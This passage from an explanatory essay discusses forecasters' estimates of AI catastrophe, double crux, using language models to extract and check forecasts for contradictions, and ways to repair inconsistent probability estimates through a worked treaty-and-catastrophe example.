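The sceptics were also more worried than their low figure for catastrophe suggested. They put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. The 30% estimate is compatible with their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 because it covers more outcomes and a much longer period.

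The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One commenter disagreed, noting that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that many things must go right to avoid extinction. Before looking for conflicts, an interviewer can guard against such omissions by restating a person's view and asking her to correct it. The project was small and its participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how much such questioning would change the minds of people with less settled views.

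Double crux, a technique popular among rationalists, is a simpler version for two people. They look for a second claim they also disagree about, where either person would change their mind about the first claim if they changed their mind about the second. If one person fears catastrophe and the other doesn't, the second claim might be that countries would obey an AI treaty. The institute's results suggest that such claims can be hard to find when the disagreement is large. But the project concentrated on questions that would resolve within a few years, so its results don't measure how well double crux works. An interviewer can use the same idea with one person. Ines's optimism about diplomacy and her high P(doom) both depended on whether countries would cheat, and asking about that resolved the conflict.

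### Using language models to find contradictions

A language model can read years of interviews and pull out every forecast in minutes. But if it compares the statements without their context, it will report false conflicts. Given only the second column of Ines's table, it could easily flag her 30% and 3% as a contradiction, because the newspaper omitted the deadline. It would also miss her strict contradiction if it compared statements only two at a time.

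When a model compares every pair of statements, false alarms increase quickly with the number of statements. Twenty statements make 190 pairs. If two of these pairs really conflict, and the model finds both but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will report about eleven conflicts, of which about nine are false.

It is safer to have the model fill in a table of events, deadlines, conditions and dates, quoting the source exactly for each entry and leaving blank any detail the speaker didn't give. A person can then check the quotations against the sources, and an ordinary program can use linear programming to test whether the numbers are consistent. To measure the model's error rate, the researcher can add known contradictions to the transcripts, along with pairs of statements that look contradictory but differ in date or condition, and count how many of each the model flags.

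The models that Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024 often made forecasts that broke the rules of probability. Those failures are a poor guide to how well a current model would spot conflicts in someone else's statements, because that is a different task and newer models are far more capable.

### Repairing a conflict

The rules of probability can show that a set of views needs to change, but not which view to give up. Before Ines thought about cheating, she put the probability of a treaty at 80%, of catastrophe with a treaty at 5%, of catastrophe without one at 40%, and of catastrophe overall at 30%. The first three figures imply an overall probability of 12%, and she could have resolved the conflict in several ways.

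She could keep the figures with the best support and change the others. If she has studied arms control for years, her 80% may deserve more trust than her guesses about AI. If her 30% is based on long reading and the other figures were quick answers, she should try to keep the 30%. Keeping it without changing the 80% or the 40% would mean raising the risk with a treaty from 5% to 27.5%.

If no figure has better support than the rest, she could change each one a little. For example, a 70% chance of a treaty, with a 10% risk if there is one and a 45% risk if there isn't, gives an overall risk of 20.5%. This avoids attributing the whole conflict to one estimate, but she should adopt the new figures only if she finds them believable.

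She could also replace her exact numbers with ranges, such as 50–80% for a treaty, 5–20% for the risk with one, 30–50% for the risk without one, and 12–30% for the overall risk. These ranges are compatible because they contain a consistent set of values: 50%, 15%, 40% and 27.5%. Using ranges is a good repair if her exact figures were more precise than her knowledge justified, but a poor one if she widens the ranges only until the conflict disappears and keeps quoting 30% and 5%.

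The calculated 12% depended on her mistaken assumption that every country would obey the treaty. Replacing her 30% with it would have been the quickest repair, but would have kept that mistake and discarded the figure that turned out to need the least correction. A good test of a revision is whether her reason for it would have persuaded her even without the conflict. The possibility that countries would cheat passes this test, since it would have been a reason to raise the 5% anyway.

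Sometimes Ines won't find such a reason straight away. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that it is generally better to draw on inconsistent beliefs than to force them all into consistency. Ines could publish her 30% with a note that it doesn't yet fit her figures on treaties, and avoid using both in the same argument. Readers would learn more from that than from a consistent 12% that she doesn't believe.
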